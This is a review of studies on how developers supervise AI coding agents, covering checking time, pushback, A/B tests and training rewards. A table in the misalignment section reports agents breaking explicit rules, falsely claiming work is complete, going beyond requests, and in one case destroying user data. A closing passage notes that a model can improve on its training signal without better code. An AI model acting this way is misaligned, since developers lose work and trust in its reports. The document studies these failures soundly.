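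Checking time also varies with the task and the person. An appendix to *Reading Between the Lines* (2024), the conference version of the study, breaks the sessions down by task. The two people who wrote routine classes spent 56% of their time checking suggestions and writing prompts. The four who prepared a dataset spent the most time thinking about what to write and looking up documentation. In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), programmers who use screen readers spent an average of 11.7 minutes reviewing the assistant's responses and 5.9 minutes writing prompts. Some of that reviewing time may reflect the accessibility of the editor rather than the quality of the code.

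### Watching an agent work

With an agent, a developer can also watch the work as it happens. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) sorts developers' activity into 14 states, with separate ones for watching the agent run, reading its reply and reviewing its changes. Ten experienced developers used Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines, in sessions of up to two and a quarter hours. Afterwards they explained how they had worked and how their code functioned, and three language models graded the explanations out of 14.

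Four developers who passed many of the tests and explained their work well spent 24.7% of their time watching the agent and only 1.5% reading source code. A fifth, who watched the agent for 11.7% of the session, passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored zero for understanding and admitted to not having really looked at any files. A sixth watched for 38.0% of the session, passed only 31 tests, and scored 10 for understanding.

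Watching may therefore have more to do with understanding the code than with getting it to work. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the two most striking cases each involve only one developer. But those cases do show that passing tests is poor evidence that a developer understands the code.

Other recordings suggest that users spend some of the time while an agent works just waiting. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) recorded people building software by prompting. The tool was generating for a quarter of the recorded time, and users did nothing but wait for 61% of that time. Becker and colleagues also labelled recordings of 74 tasks, and found that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching, and a larger share reviewing, prompting, waiting and idle.

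Developers can take a more passive role and still finish much sooner. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared Copilot's agent with its chat assistant in an experiment with 24 developers. The agent cut average completion time by 61.7% but did not significantly improve the correctness of the code. Developers shifted from actively collaborating with the tool towards passively supervising it, which Appelt and Glauben fear could lead them to over-rely on it and lose skills.

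### Two years of editor logs

A recording covers an hour or two, but developers' habits may take months to change. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from JetBrains editors from October 2022 to October 2024. The logs came from 400 developers who had used the JetBrains AI Assistant at least once a month from April 2024 onwards and 400 who had never used it. They also surveyed 62 developers who used AI tools.

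The logs contain about 152 million events, but no labels for what the developer was thinking or trying to do. The researchers therefore chose a countable action to represent each of five aspects of work. The table shows how much the monthly count changed, on average, with each passing month, next to the survey answers on the same aspect:

| Aspect and logged action | AI users | Non-users | Survey of AI users |
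|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity: characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% report an increase |
| Code quality: debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 | 48% report better quality |
| Editing: deletions | +102 | +7.6 | 44% report more, 50% no change |
| Reuse: pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37% report more, 19% less |
| Context switching: returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% report more, 21% less |

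Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes how developers work in ways they often don't notice. Context switching is the clearest example. The logs show that it rose among AI users, but about as many respondents reported a decrease as an increase. Respondents' answers about editing were closer to the logs, which suggest an increase. Half noticed no change, but most of the others reported more editing.

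Unlike METR's trial, the comparison can't show that any particular developer was mistaken, because the survey respondents were not the people in the logs. The survey questions also don't closely match the logged actions. A developer can start the debugger more often because the code has more faults or because they are investigating it more carefully. The amount of typing is an equally doubtful proxy for productivity, since assistants are partly meant to save typing.

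The trends are also weak evidence about what AI caused. The statistical model fits one straight line per group to the whole two years, but developers counted as AI users if they used the assistant regularly in the last few months, so some of their increase may have come before they adopted it. AI users were also generally more active in the editor than non-users, and some "non-users" may have relied on ChatGPT or Copilot instead.

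Schrijver's *Beyond Acceptance Rates* uses a larger sample of JetBrains data, from about 26,000 users. Users with AI assistance had longer sessions and typed more per hour, but in most of the editors they ran their code less often. Schrijver notes that longer sessions may mean the developer is absorbed in the work or needs more time to sort out the assistant's code.

### Comparing changes between groups

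A comparison of developers before and after they adopt an assistant avoids some of these problems, because each person is compared with themselves. But other things change over the same months, such as a project's workload or the habits of the whole profession. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a control group that did not adopt:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (controls after − controls before).

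Suppose that developers approve 40% of the pull requests they review before they adopt agents and 50% afterwards, while approvals in the control group rise from 35% to 45% over the same period. The estimated effect of adopting agents is (50 − 40) − (45 − 35), or zero, so the adopters' higher approval rate is not evidence that agents made them more lenient.

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they began working with agents, and compared them with 228 developers from projects without agent activity. After adoption, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in the comparison group, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development.

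Two other results did set the adopters apart. Their pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, and their testing improved slightly on all three measures. Their coding effort stayed about the same. Awan takes this as evidence that developers do more documentation and testing when working with agents. But agents can also write descriptions and tests, so longer descriptions don't necessarily mean the developer put in more effort.

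The method assumes that, without agents, the adopters would have changed by the same amount as the controls. Researchers can make this more plausible by choosing controls similar to the adopters. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), for example, compared projects that adopted Cursor with matched projects that never did. The assumption can still fail if some of Awan's control developers used agents without leaving a signature. The subtraction would then remove part of the agents' effect.

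In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used the same public dataset, AIDev, and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Among 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 agent pull requests, the share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half.

In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests 7 percentage points less often than human pull requests in the same projects. By June, they approved the agents' pull requests 10 points more often. The gap reversed because approval of agent code rose while approval of human code fell.

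Awan tests whether reviewing changed more in projects with agents than in projects without them, while Yu and colleagues test whether reviewers' treatment of agent code changed more than their treatment of human code. Reviewers could become more lenient towards agents even if their reviewing as a whole changed no more than it did in projects without agents. It is harder to explain why approval of human code fell in Yu and colleagues' study while reviews became more permissive in Awan's control projects, which had no agents. Differences between the projects may be responsible. The 17-point shift is also a change in monthly averages, which did not all cover the same reviewers and pull requests.

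### What happens during a pause

Timing data contain many intervals with no visible activity. A developer who stops typing for four minutes may be working out the cause of a bug, lost, or away from the desk. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) reports that some studies of students' keystrokes treat pauses as a sign of disengagement, while others treat them as a sign of mental effort or a difficult task.

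A common-sense remedy is to leave out long pauses, but any cut-off makes mistakes in both directions. A five-minute limit, for example, counts a four-minute coffee break as work and leaves out six minutes of hard thought.

More detailed telemetry helps only a little. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict the states that programmers had chosen, using information such as the code, the suggestion and the programmer's previous actions. It was right 30.8% of the time, compared with 24.9% for always guessing the most common state. They trained it on only 20 people's sessions for each test, so more data might improve it.

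Screen recordings leave the same doubt because, as Qiao and colleagues point out, a developer can leave a window open while looking elsewhere, or read without touching the mouse. They suggest eye tracking, which would show where people look, though someone can stare at a function without understanding it. Asking programmers soon afterwards, as Mozannar and colleagues did, gives a better idea of what they were thinking, but it takes too long to do for thousands of sessions.

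The problem is worse for code review, where the measured time often includes the wait before the reviewer starts. Yu and colleagues measured the time from the opening of a pull request to the review, and the median rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. A reviewer who leaves a pull request until the next morning and then approves it in two minutes may have a delay of 15 hours. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to longer queues and believe that reviewers spent less time inspecting the code, but this remains a guess because nobody timed the inspection.

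### Earned trust or complacency

Yu and colleagues based their guess partly on comments, which fell from an average of 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. The researchers consider this more consistent with habit than with well-founded trust. But better code from agents would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers would have less to comment on. The study did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved.

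Checking less can be sensible when an agent rarely makes mistakes. Suppose checking a change takes five minutes and finds every fault, and each missed fault leads to two hours of extra work. If one change in 10 has a fault, checking saves an average of 12 minutes per change, which is more than the five it takes. If the agent improves until only one change in 100 has a fault, checking still takes five minutes but saves an average of only 1.2. The calculation would be different for code that handles payments, where a single fault could do much more damage.

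*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on people who supervise automated systems, describes complacency as monitoring that falls below an appropriate level and leads to failures. A fall in checking time is therefore not enough to show complacency. Researchers also need to know how much checking the work required and whether faults got through. According to the paper, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, so a good record can encourage both justified trust and carelessness.

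A developer may also have trouble telling which of the two it is, because someone who checks less finds fewer faults. That makes the agent look more reliable and seems to justify checking even less.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed the same developers twice. Some reported becoming less cautious, while others reported spending more time asking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure. Overall, their work had shifted towards verification.

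Some developers may skim changes because they can't keep up, even if they don't trust the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agent-generated code.

Measuring checking time more accurately would not separate these explanations, but a team could investigate its own case by having a second person thoroughly check a random sample of approved changes. If that person finds few serious faults even as checking time falls, the trust is probably justified. A rise in serious faults would mean the reviewers are checking too little, whether from complacency or from having too much to read.

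## Corrections and interruptions in agent sessions

When developers check an agent's work and find a problem, they often tell the agent, and the session log keeps the message. Baumann and colleagues counted these messages in the SWE-chat sessions. They divided pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports, and counted interruptions and the agent's clarifying questions separately. These invented examples come from the online shop:

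| Event | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The user supplies missing information or redirects the agent | The agent charges delivery on every item. The developer replies, "Charge once per order." |
| Rejection | The user refuses or reverses the work without proposing a fix | The agent adds a pop-up about free delivery. The developer replies, "Undo that." |
| Failure report | The user says that the result doesn't work | The agent reports that it has fixed the voucher bug. The developer replies, "It still charges me for delivery." |
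| Interruption | The user stops the agent while it is working | The developer asks for a new sentence on the delivery page, and the agent starts installing software. The developer stops it. |
| Clarifying question | The agent stops to ask the user something | The developer asks for express delivery. The agent asks whether to offer it abroad. |

A message that builds on the agent's work, such as "now add a test", is not pushback. Whether a message is a new request or a correction depends on what came before. "Make the button blue" is a new request if nobody has mentioned the colour, but a correction if the developer has already asked for blue.

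### How often developers push back

In the September 2026 release of SWE-chat, users pushed back after 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, so one or the other happened 50.2% of the time. A turn is one user prompt and the agent's work in response. The agent asked a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. These figures cover the Claude Code sessions, which made up 69% of all sessions.

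Pushback was about equally common whether or not the agent wrote nearly all the code, but it varied with the task. It reached 74% for work on user interfaces, possibly because a developer can see at a glance that a button is in the wrong place.

A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, labelled each message after reading the session up to that point. To test it, two people first labelled 90 messages independently. They agreed on whether a message was pushback in 94% of cases (kappa 0.89), and in 89% when they also had to choose the type. Qwen matched the people's final labels on 79 of 100 messages for whether the message was pushback, and on 67 for the type. GPT-5.4 matched 83 and 74, but was much more expensive to run on whole transcripts.

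With 21% of labels wrong, the true rate of pushback could range from about 25%, if every error were an ordinary message labelled as pushback, to about 67%, if every error were missed pushback. Neither extreme is likely, but "about half of all turns" is a rough figure. One likely source of false alarms is a message such as "the checkout is broken, find out why" about an old bug, because the model's instructions favour the pushback label in unclear cases with words such as "broken".

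Pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, even though the share of agents' code that reached the commit rose from 44% to 59% between the two releases. If both signals measured the same quality, pushback should have fallen. Developers may have started asking for more, or newer users may comment more.

### Interruptions and questions from the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that the gap widened as tasks became more complex. In SWE-chat, users interrupted agents more often than agents stopped to ask for clarification, which surprised Baumann and colleagues.

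The two studies may have counted different things. SWE-chat's example of a clarifying question is a call to a tool that shows the user a list of options. Anthropic had Claude read each session and judge why the agent had stopped. The reasons included offering a choice between approaches (35% of stops), asking for passwords or access (12%) and seeking approval (11%). A question at the end of an ordinary reply could count in the second method but not in the first. The samples also differed. Anthropic drew on all interactive use of its product in late 2025 and early 2026, while SWE-chat covers volunteers with public projects over a later period.

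Anthropic also classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users were supplying missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. At least 19% of interruptions were not complaints about the agent's work, because users had already received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

In SWE-chat, the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns was to finish its plan and move on to carrying it out, though this action makes up only 0.1% of all actions. A developer who stops the agent there has rejected the plan before it changed any code, so a misunderstanding found at that point wastes little work.

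The interruption rate also rises with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. The more experienced users also let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, up from about 20% for the newer users. Anthropic suggests that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve actions one at a time, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. A team's interruption rate can therefore rise as its members gain experience, even if the agent hasn't become worse.

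### Misalignment in 20,574 sessions

When a developer corrects an agent by saying "charge once per order", a pushback count doesn't distinguish a new instruction from a repeated one. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for misalignment, which they define as the agent departing from what the developer asked for or meant. They counted it only if the developer then objected in the conversation. They studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat's first release.

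GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and extracted episodes of misalignment, with quotations as evidence. A second pass checked whether the quotations supported each claim of misalignment and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 episodes. Many of the rejected episodes were about something the agent supposedly hadn't done but may have done outside the visible log. Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

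The episodes took seven main forms. The shares add up to more than 100% because one episode can have several forms:

| Form | Share of episodes | Example from the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit rule | 38.3% | The agent keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it not to |
| Misreading the request | 27.0% | The developer asks for pagination and gets endless scrolling instead of numbered pages |
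| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | The agent reports that all ten tasks are complete, and the feature then fails with a database error |
| Faulty code | 17.8% | A new test expects the year 1961 where the program correctly gives 1936 |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | The agent blames old settings for errors that are in the project's own files |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | The developer asks why a slide is in landscape format, and the agent changes the format |
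| Badly formed commands | 2.9% | The agent joins two commands with a symbol that the developer's system doesn't accept |

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. In 11 episodes the damage was hard to undo, including one in which an agent's changes to a cloud service destroyed user data. These severity figures are approximate, because GPT-5.4 matched the human labels for severity only 64% of the time.

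The log showed a resolution in 9.3% of episodes. The rest may include resolved episodes, because developers often report a failure but say nothing once the agent has fixed it. Among the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3.0%. The last figure is low partly because the data include only episodes in which a developer objected, which leaves out mistakes the agent found and repaired before the developer noticed.

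Tang and colleagues found about five episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions, about two-thirds of which came from SWE-chat. That is far below SWE-chat's pushback rate of 46%. Some of the gap comes from Tang and colleagues' strict checking and from episodes that span several messages. But much pushback is probably ordinary steering, in which the developer adds a detail that the agent did not have.

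Agents inside code editors had about 13 episodes per 100 messages, more than agents on the command line. A larger share of the episodes in editors involved faulty code (22.9%, compared with 8.5% on the command line), while nearly half of those on the command line involved broken rules. The two groups used different agents for different work, so the setting may not be the cause of these differences.

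Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment became less frequent per message, but broken rules and misreporting grew as a share of it. Persistence measures could easily miss this shift, because a developer may keep every line of code that an agent wrongly reports having tested.

### Experts, changed goals and silent exits

Consider three invented sessions at the shop, counting the messages after each developer's first request:

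| Session | Messages | Pushback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert corrects the rounding, tax and currency rules one by one | 8 | 6 (75%) | Correct code, committed |
| A developer switches from flat-rate delivery to delivery by weight | 4 | 2 (50%) | Correct code, committed |
| A beginner asks two questions, doesn't follow the answers and closes the program | 2 | 0 (0%) | Nothing |

The pushback rate ranks these sessions in the wrong order, and sessions with exacting experts are common. Baumann and colleagues had a language model assign each session's user to one of four types. The most common was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects details of how the agent carries it out. Even in vibe coding, where the agent writes nearly all the committed code, 36.7% of sessions had this type of user.

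Sessions tend to go better when the user has more expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task at hand. A session counted as a verified success if the user appeared to achieve the goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or a commit. After adjustment for the kind of work and its estimated value, 15% of novices' sessions were verified successes, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. One sign of expertise in the ratings was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. The study therefore can't show that correcting an agent causes success, but its results make it hard to justify counting every correction against a session.

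The developer who switches to delivery by weight has also found no fault in the agent's work, but SWE-chat's labelling instructions count a message such as "actually, let's do X instead" as a correction. Baumann and colleagues have a separate user type for people who change their goal, which covers 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of the others. But one change of mind in an otherwise steady session might not put a user in that group. A better test for a correction is whether the instruction appeared earlier in the conversation. If it didn't, the agent may have done what the developer wanted at the time.

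Users who quit without objecting are the most serious problem for the pushback rate, because they make a bad assistant look good. If an assistant drives beginners away, its pushback rate may even fall. Anthropic found that, among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

### Success ratings and missing failures

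A rating of the whole session can reflect how it ended. Baumann and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score each session from 0 to 100, based on the conversation, a summary of the agent's actions and any commits. The mean was 73.2, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50, so frequent pushback is compatible with success.

The scoring instructions treat repeated corrections as a bad sign, so a session may get a lower rating because the user is an exacting expert. People also find the scale hard to use consistently. Two people ranked 90 sessions in a similar order (a correlation of 0.76), but the agreement between their scores was only 0.50 on a measure where 1 means identical scores. The model's agreement with the human scores was 0.60. Ratings like these can help a researcher find very bad sessions, but they are too imprecise for small differences between assistants to mean much.

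The mean is also probably too high, because SWE-chat lacks most abandoned sessions. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If abandoned sessions make up a share *a* of all sessions and each scores zero, the true mean is

(1 − *a*) × 73.2.

If 20% of all sessions are abandoned and missing from the records, and each counts as zero, the mean falls from 73.2 to 58.6. At 30%, it falls to 51.2. Zero is a harsh score, since a developer may learn something useful from a session and commit nothing. But missing sessions could still distort a comparison. If two assistants both average 73.2 in their recorded sessions, and one is missing 10% of its sessions and the other 20%, their means over all sessions would be 65.9 and 58.6 with the same scoring.

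Failures can also go unnoticed in conversations that researchers do have. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 on all kinds of subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 62,557 of them as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no open sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed. Common patterns included an abrupt end to the conversation, a plausible answer to the wrong question, and a confident wrong answer that the user accepted.

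The 79% probably overstates the problem for coding agents. Most of the conversations had only one user message, so there was no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, invisible failures made up 50% of the total. Of the ten most common subjects, software development also had the strongest association with visible failure, perhaps because code that doesn't run is easy to notice.

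Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The second result is weak evidence about users, because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers. But even if only half of failures are invisible, a team that relies on complaints will miss a large share of them.

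### The agent's own record

The agent's actions leave evidence even when the user says nothing. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, define several measures that software can calculate from a log. Three of them are:

- Repeated failures: how often the agent repeats an action immediately after it fails, and fails again.
- Exploration share: the proportion of actions that search for, list or read files.
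- Unproductive tail: the number of actions after the last successful edit to the program itself or the last passing test, whichever comes later.

Suppose the shop's agent searches for the delivery function, reads it and edits it. It runs the tests, which fail, then runs them again without changing anything, and they fail again. It edits the function once more, the tests pass, and it reads one more file before finishing. The search and the two reads are exploration, which makes up three of the eight actions, or 37.5%. The second failed test run is the one repeated failure, and the final read is an unproductive tail of one action.

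That last action may have been a sensible final check, so "unproductive" is a harsh word for it. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to "xHigh", the share of runs in which it inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. These inspections lengthen the tail unless a passing test follows them. The average tail still stayed at about six actions, while the total rose from 31 to 54, mostly because the agent explored more.

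### Process and success on the same tasks

To find out whether such measures predict success, researchers need many agents to attempt the same tasks. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with tests that check whether a solution is correct. No developer takes part, so the results cover correctness but not the experience of working with the agent.

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 agents on 500 tasks from real Python projects. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Agents also take more steps on hard tasks and fail those more often, so a long run doesn't by itself show that an agent is lost.

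The researchers therefore looked at the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, and compared runs on the same task. The result reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks. A developer can still take a long run as a sign that a task is difficult, but it isn't good evidence that the agent is working badly. The reversal also doesn't show that any given agent would do better by working longer, because the runs compared on each task came from different agents.

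The order of work was more informative about success. Agents whose first edit came later solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that used a larger share of their steps for testing also tended to solve more tasks (0.50), although one solved 78% of them with almost no testing.

All the agents faced the same tasks, so task difficulty can't explain these correlations, but differences between the underlying language models might. Each agent worked similarly on small and large tasks, and the stronger models generally read before editing. Telling a weaker model to read more first might therefore not help it much.

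Badertdinov and Golubev held success nearly constant by comparing pairs of agents whose success rates were within one percentage point of each other. They picked 60 such pairs from 143,209 runs, and the agents in each pair used the same surrounding software but different models. In 58 of the pairs, the agents differed reliably on at least three of six process measures. When the researchers split a single agent's runs in half and compared the halves, this happened less than 1% of the time.

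On one task that both models solved in all five attempts, Claude Opus 5 averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.0 actions and 3.4 test runs. A company that judged agents by their number of actions or tests would see a large difference between the two, even though their success rates were the same. The extra actions may still take more time and cost more money.

Neither study reports whether repeated failures or a long tail are associated with failure on the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe one suggestive pair of runs on a bug that needed a one-line fix. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, made a single edit and succeeded, while GPT-4 took 36 actions, produced 28 syntax errors and failed. The measures also need more checking. Badertdinov and Golubev compared their software's labels for individual actions with the consensus of six language models. The labels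 matched 82% of the time for the main type of action, but the measures that depend on sequences of actions were not validated.

An agent can also work in an orderly way and still be wrong. Twelve of the 500 tasks needed only a small change to one file, but none of the 19 agents solved them. The best agents found the right file every time and edited it in ten of the twelve cases. In one task, saving and reloading a chart doubled its resolution on some screens. The best agent spent 61 steps changing how four files handled the display, but the fault was in three lines of the code that saved the chart. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents' fixes for these tasks passed the tests the agents had written themselves, so their runs could have shown no sign of a problem by the measures above.

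## Comparing and training assistants on these signals

Developers at work choose their own tasks and often their own assistant, whereas a benchmark gives every agent the same tasks. Suppose half the developers at the online shop pick assistant A and half pick B, and more of A's code is still in the file after ten minutes. A may write better code, but if the most experienced developers prefer A and use it mainly for routine jobs, more of its code would probably remain even if both assistants ran on the same model. A researcher can adjust for experience and type of task, but not for differences that nobody recorded, such as how carefully each developer reads a suggestion before accepting it.

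Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average before the test starts, in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. METR used it to compare tasks with and without AI. Any later gap in retention comes from the assistants or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance alone would typically produce. Software companies call this kind of experiment an A/B test.

The company also has to decide whether to randomize by suggestion, developer or team. Randomizing by suggestion compares both assistants with the same developer, but poor suggestions from A may make the developer warier of B's. Assigning each developer one assistant avoids this, but colleagues can still affect each other, for example if a developer who uses B has to clean up code that A wrote. Assigning one assistant to each whole team removes most of that problem but leaves fewer units to compare.

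### Retention among accepted suggestions

A randomised test can still give the wrong answer if the company measures retention only among accepted suggestions. Suppose each assistant shows 100 suggestions:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 30 | 50 |
| Kept after ten minutes | 24 | 35 |
| Kept, as a share of accepted | 80% | 70% |
| Kept, as a share of shown | 24% | 35% |

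B looks worse by one ratio and better by the other. Acceptance happens after the random assignment and depends on the assistant, so the 30 suggestions accepted from A and the 50 accepted from B are not comparable sets. B's 50 may include 30 suggestions as good as A's, of which developers kept 24, and another 20, of which they kept 11. Those extra 20 lower B's retention to 70%, even though they gave developers 11 more useful pieces of code.

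B isn't necessarily better, because developers accepted and then discarded 15 of its suggestions, compared with six of A's. If each kept suggestion saves 20 seconds, B saves more time than A only if each discarded one wastes less than about 24 seconds.

Medical researchers avoid this problem with "intention to treat" analysis, which counts everyone assigned to a treatment, including those who stopped taking it. Studies of coding assistants can do the same by counting kept code per developer or per request, including developers who gave up on the assistant. Survival among merged lines has the same weakness as retention among accepted suggestions, and so do the tiny differences between models in DECODE, which covers only accepted completions.

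The number of suggestions shown is not a safe denominator either, because the assistant decides when to show one. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*, by GitHub, gives A/B results for three releases of a model that predicts a developer's next change. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give similar figures for Tab, the inline assistant in the Cursor editor. Multiplying the two changes gives the change in accepted suggestions, assuming that both are relative changes:

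| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |

With the three releases that had the largest rises in acceptance rate, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before, or slightly fewer. These releases may still be improvements, since developers had complained to GitHub about too many suggestions, and in the November test they hid suggestions 25.6% less often.

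### How many suggestions a test needs

Small differences in retention take a lot of data to detect. For two groups with true retention rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the number of independent suggestions needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 61% against 60%, n is about 37,500.

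But suggestions to the same developer are not independent, because developers range from keeping nearly everything to rewriting nearly everything. If each developer contributes *m* suggestions and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of suggestions is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 50 suggestions per developer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so each group needs about 221,000 suggestions from 4,400 developers.

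Collecting more suggestions from each developer barely reduces the number of developers needed. With 500 suggestions per developer, each group would still need about 3,800. A company with 50 developers, each contributing 1,000 suggestions, could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. For most teams, a small change in their own retention figures is therefore not a reason to switch assistants.

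Large companies have enough users for A/B tests, but running many tests makes a false positive more likely. GitHub tried nearly thirty candidate models in the summer of 2025 before one replaced the May version. If a company ran thirty A/B tests of models that were no better than its current one, there would be about a 53% chance that at least one would look significantly better. Repeating the test on the winner guards against this. It also gives a fairer estimate of the winner's advantage, because luck tends to inflate the estimate from the test that selected it.

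### Tests at Cursor and GitHub

Cursor runs such tests on its coding agent. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define a "Keep Rate" as the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals, which they don't specify. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from the user's replies whether the user was satisfied. Heule and Katz treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success and pasting in an error report as a reliable sign of failure. The error report is more convincing, since a developer may also move on before a fault appears.

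Cursor tested a more expensive model for summarising long conversations and dropped the idea because it made a negligible difference to quality. This was a good use of fast signals, because it saved the company from paying more for an improvement that users didn't notice.

Another test looked at semantic search, which lets an agent find code by meaning instead of exact wording. Cursor reported in November 2025 that it improved code retention and reduced requests from dissatisfied users. According to an outside summary by ZenML (2025), retention rose by 0.3% overall and 2.6% in large codebases. Another outside summary, AI Engineer (2026), puts the threshold for a large codebase at 1,000 files. It also notes that both groups used the same model, so the search tool is the likely cause of the improvement.

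An average effect of 0.3% may still matter, because many requests don't need the tool. If only one request in ten benefited, the average benefit to those requests would be about 3%. But if 60% of edits normally stayed in place, a 0.3% relative increase would be 0.18 percentage points, and the test would need about 1.2 million independent edits in each group to detect it.

By 2023, GitHub was judging changes to Copilot by acceptance and retained characters. In GitHub (2023), a member of the team credits a "huge lift" in both to including similar text from the developer's other open tabs. GitHub reported that a later completion model raised accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If the number of suggestions shown stayed the same, retained characters per accepted suggestion rose by only about 7%. GitHub says it releases a model only when improvements are statistically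 significant under real workloads, but it doesn't publish the sample sizes or confidence intervals.

Both companies sell the assistants they are testing and choose which results to publish. They mostly report relative changes without a starting level, so an outsider can't tell whether a 2% gain takes retention from 50% to 51% or from 80% to 81.6%. Random assignment still makes their results better evidence about cause than a comparison of self-selected users.

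### Training on users' responses

A company can also use these signals to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, each receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

Cursor Tab shows how the choice of reward shapes behaviour. In the simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

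0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training favours showing no suggestion below that level. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size. Replacing "accepted" with "still present after ten minutes" would train the model for retention instead, but each reward would require a ten-minute wait.

Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its agent, in a cycle of about five hours: it collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model and checks it on fixed tests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a 2026 A/B test of Composer 1.5, agent edits persisted 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Some of the fall in dissatisfaction may come from the shorter wait. The results would also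 be more persuasive if they included an outcome clearly separate from the reward, such as later bug fixes, because a model trained on a signal should improve on that signal whether or not its code gets better.

### Training a critic on code survival

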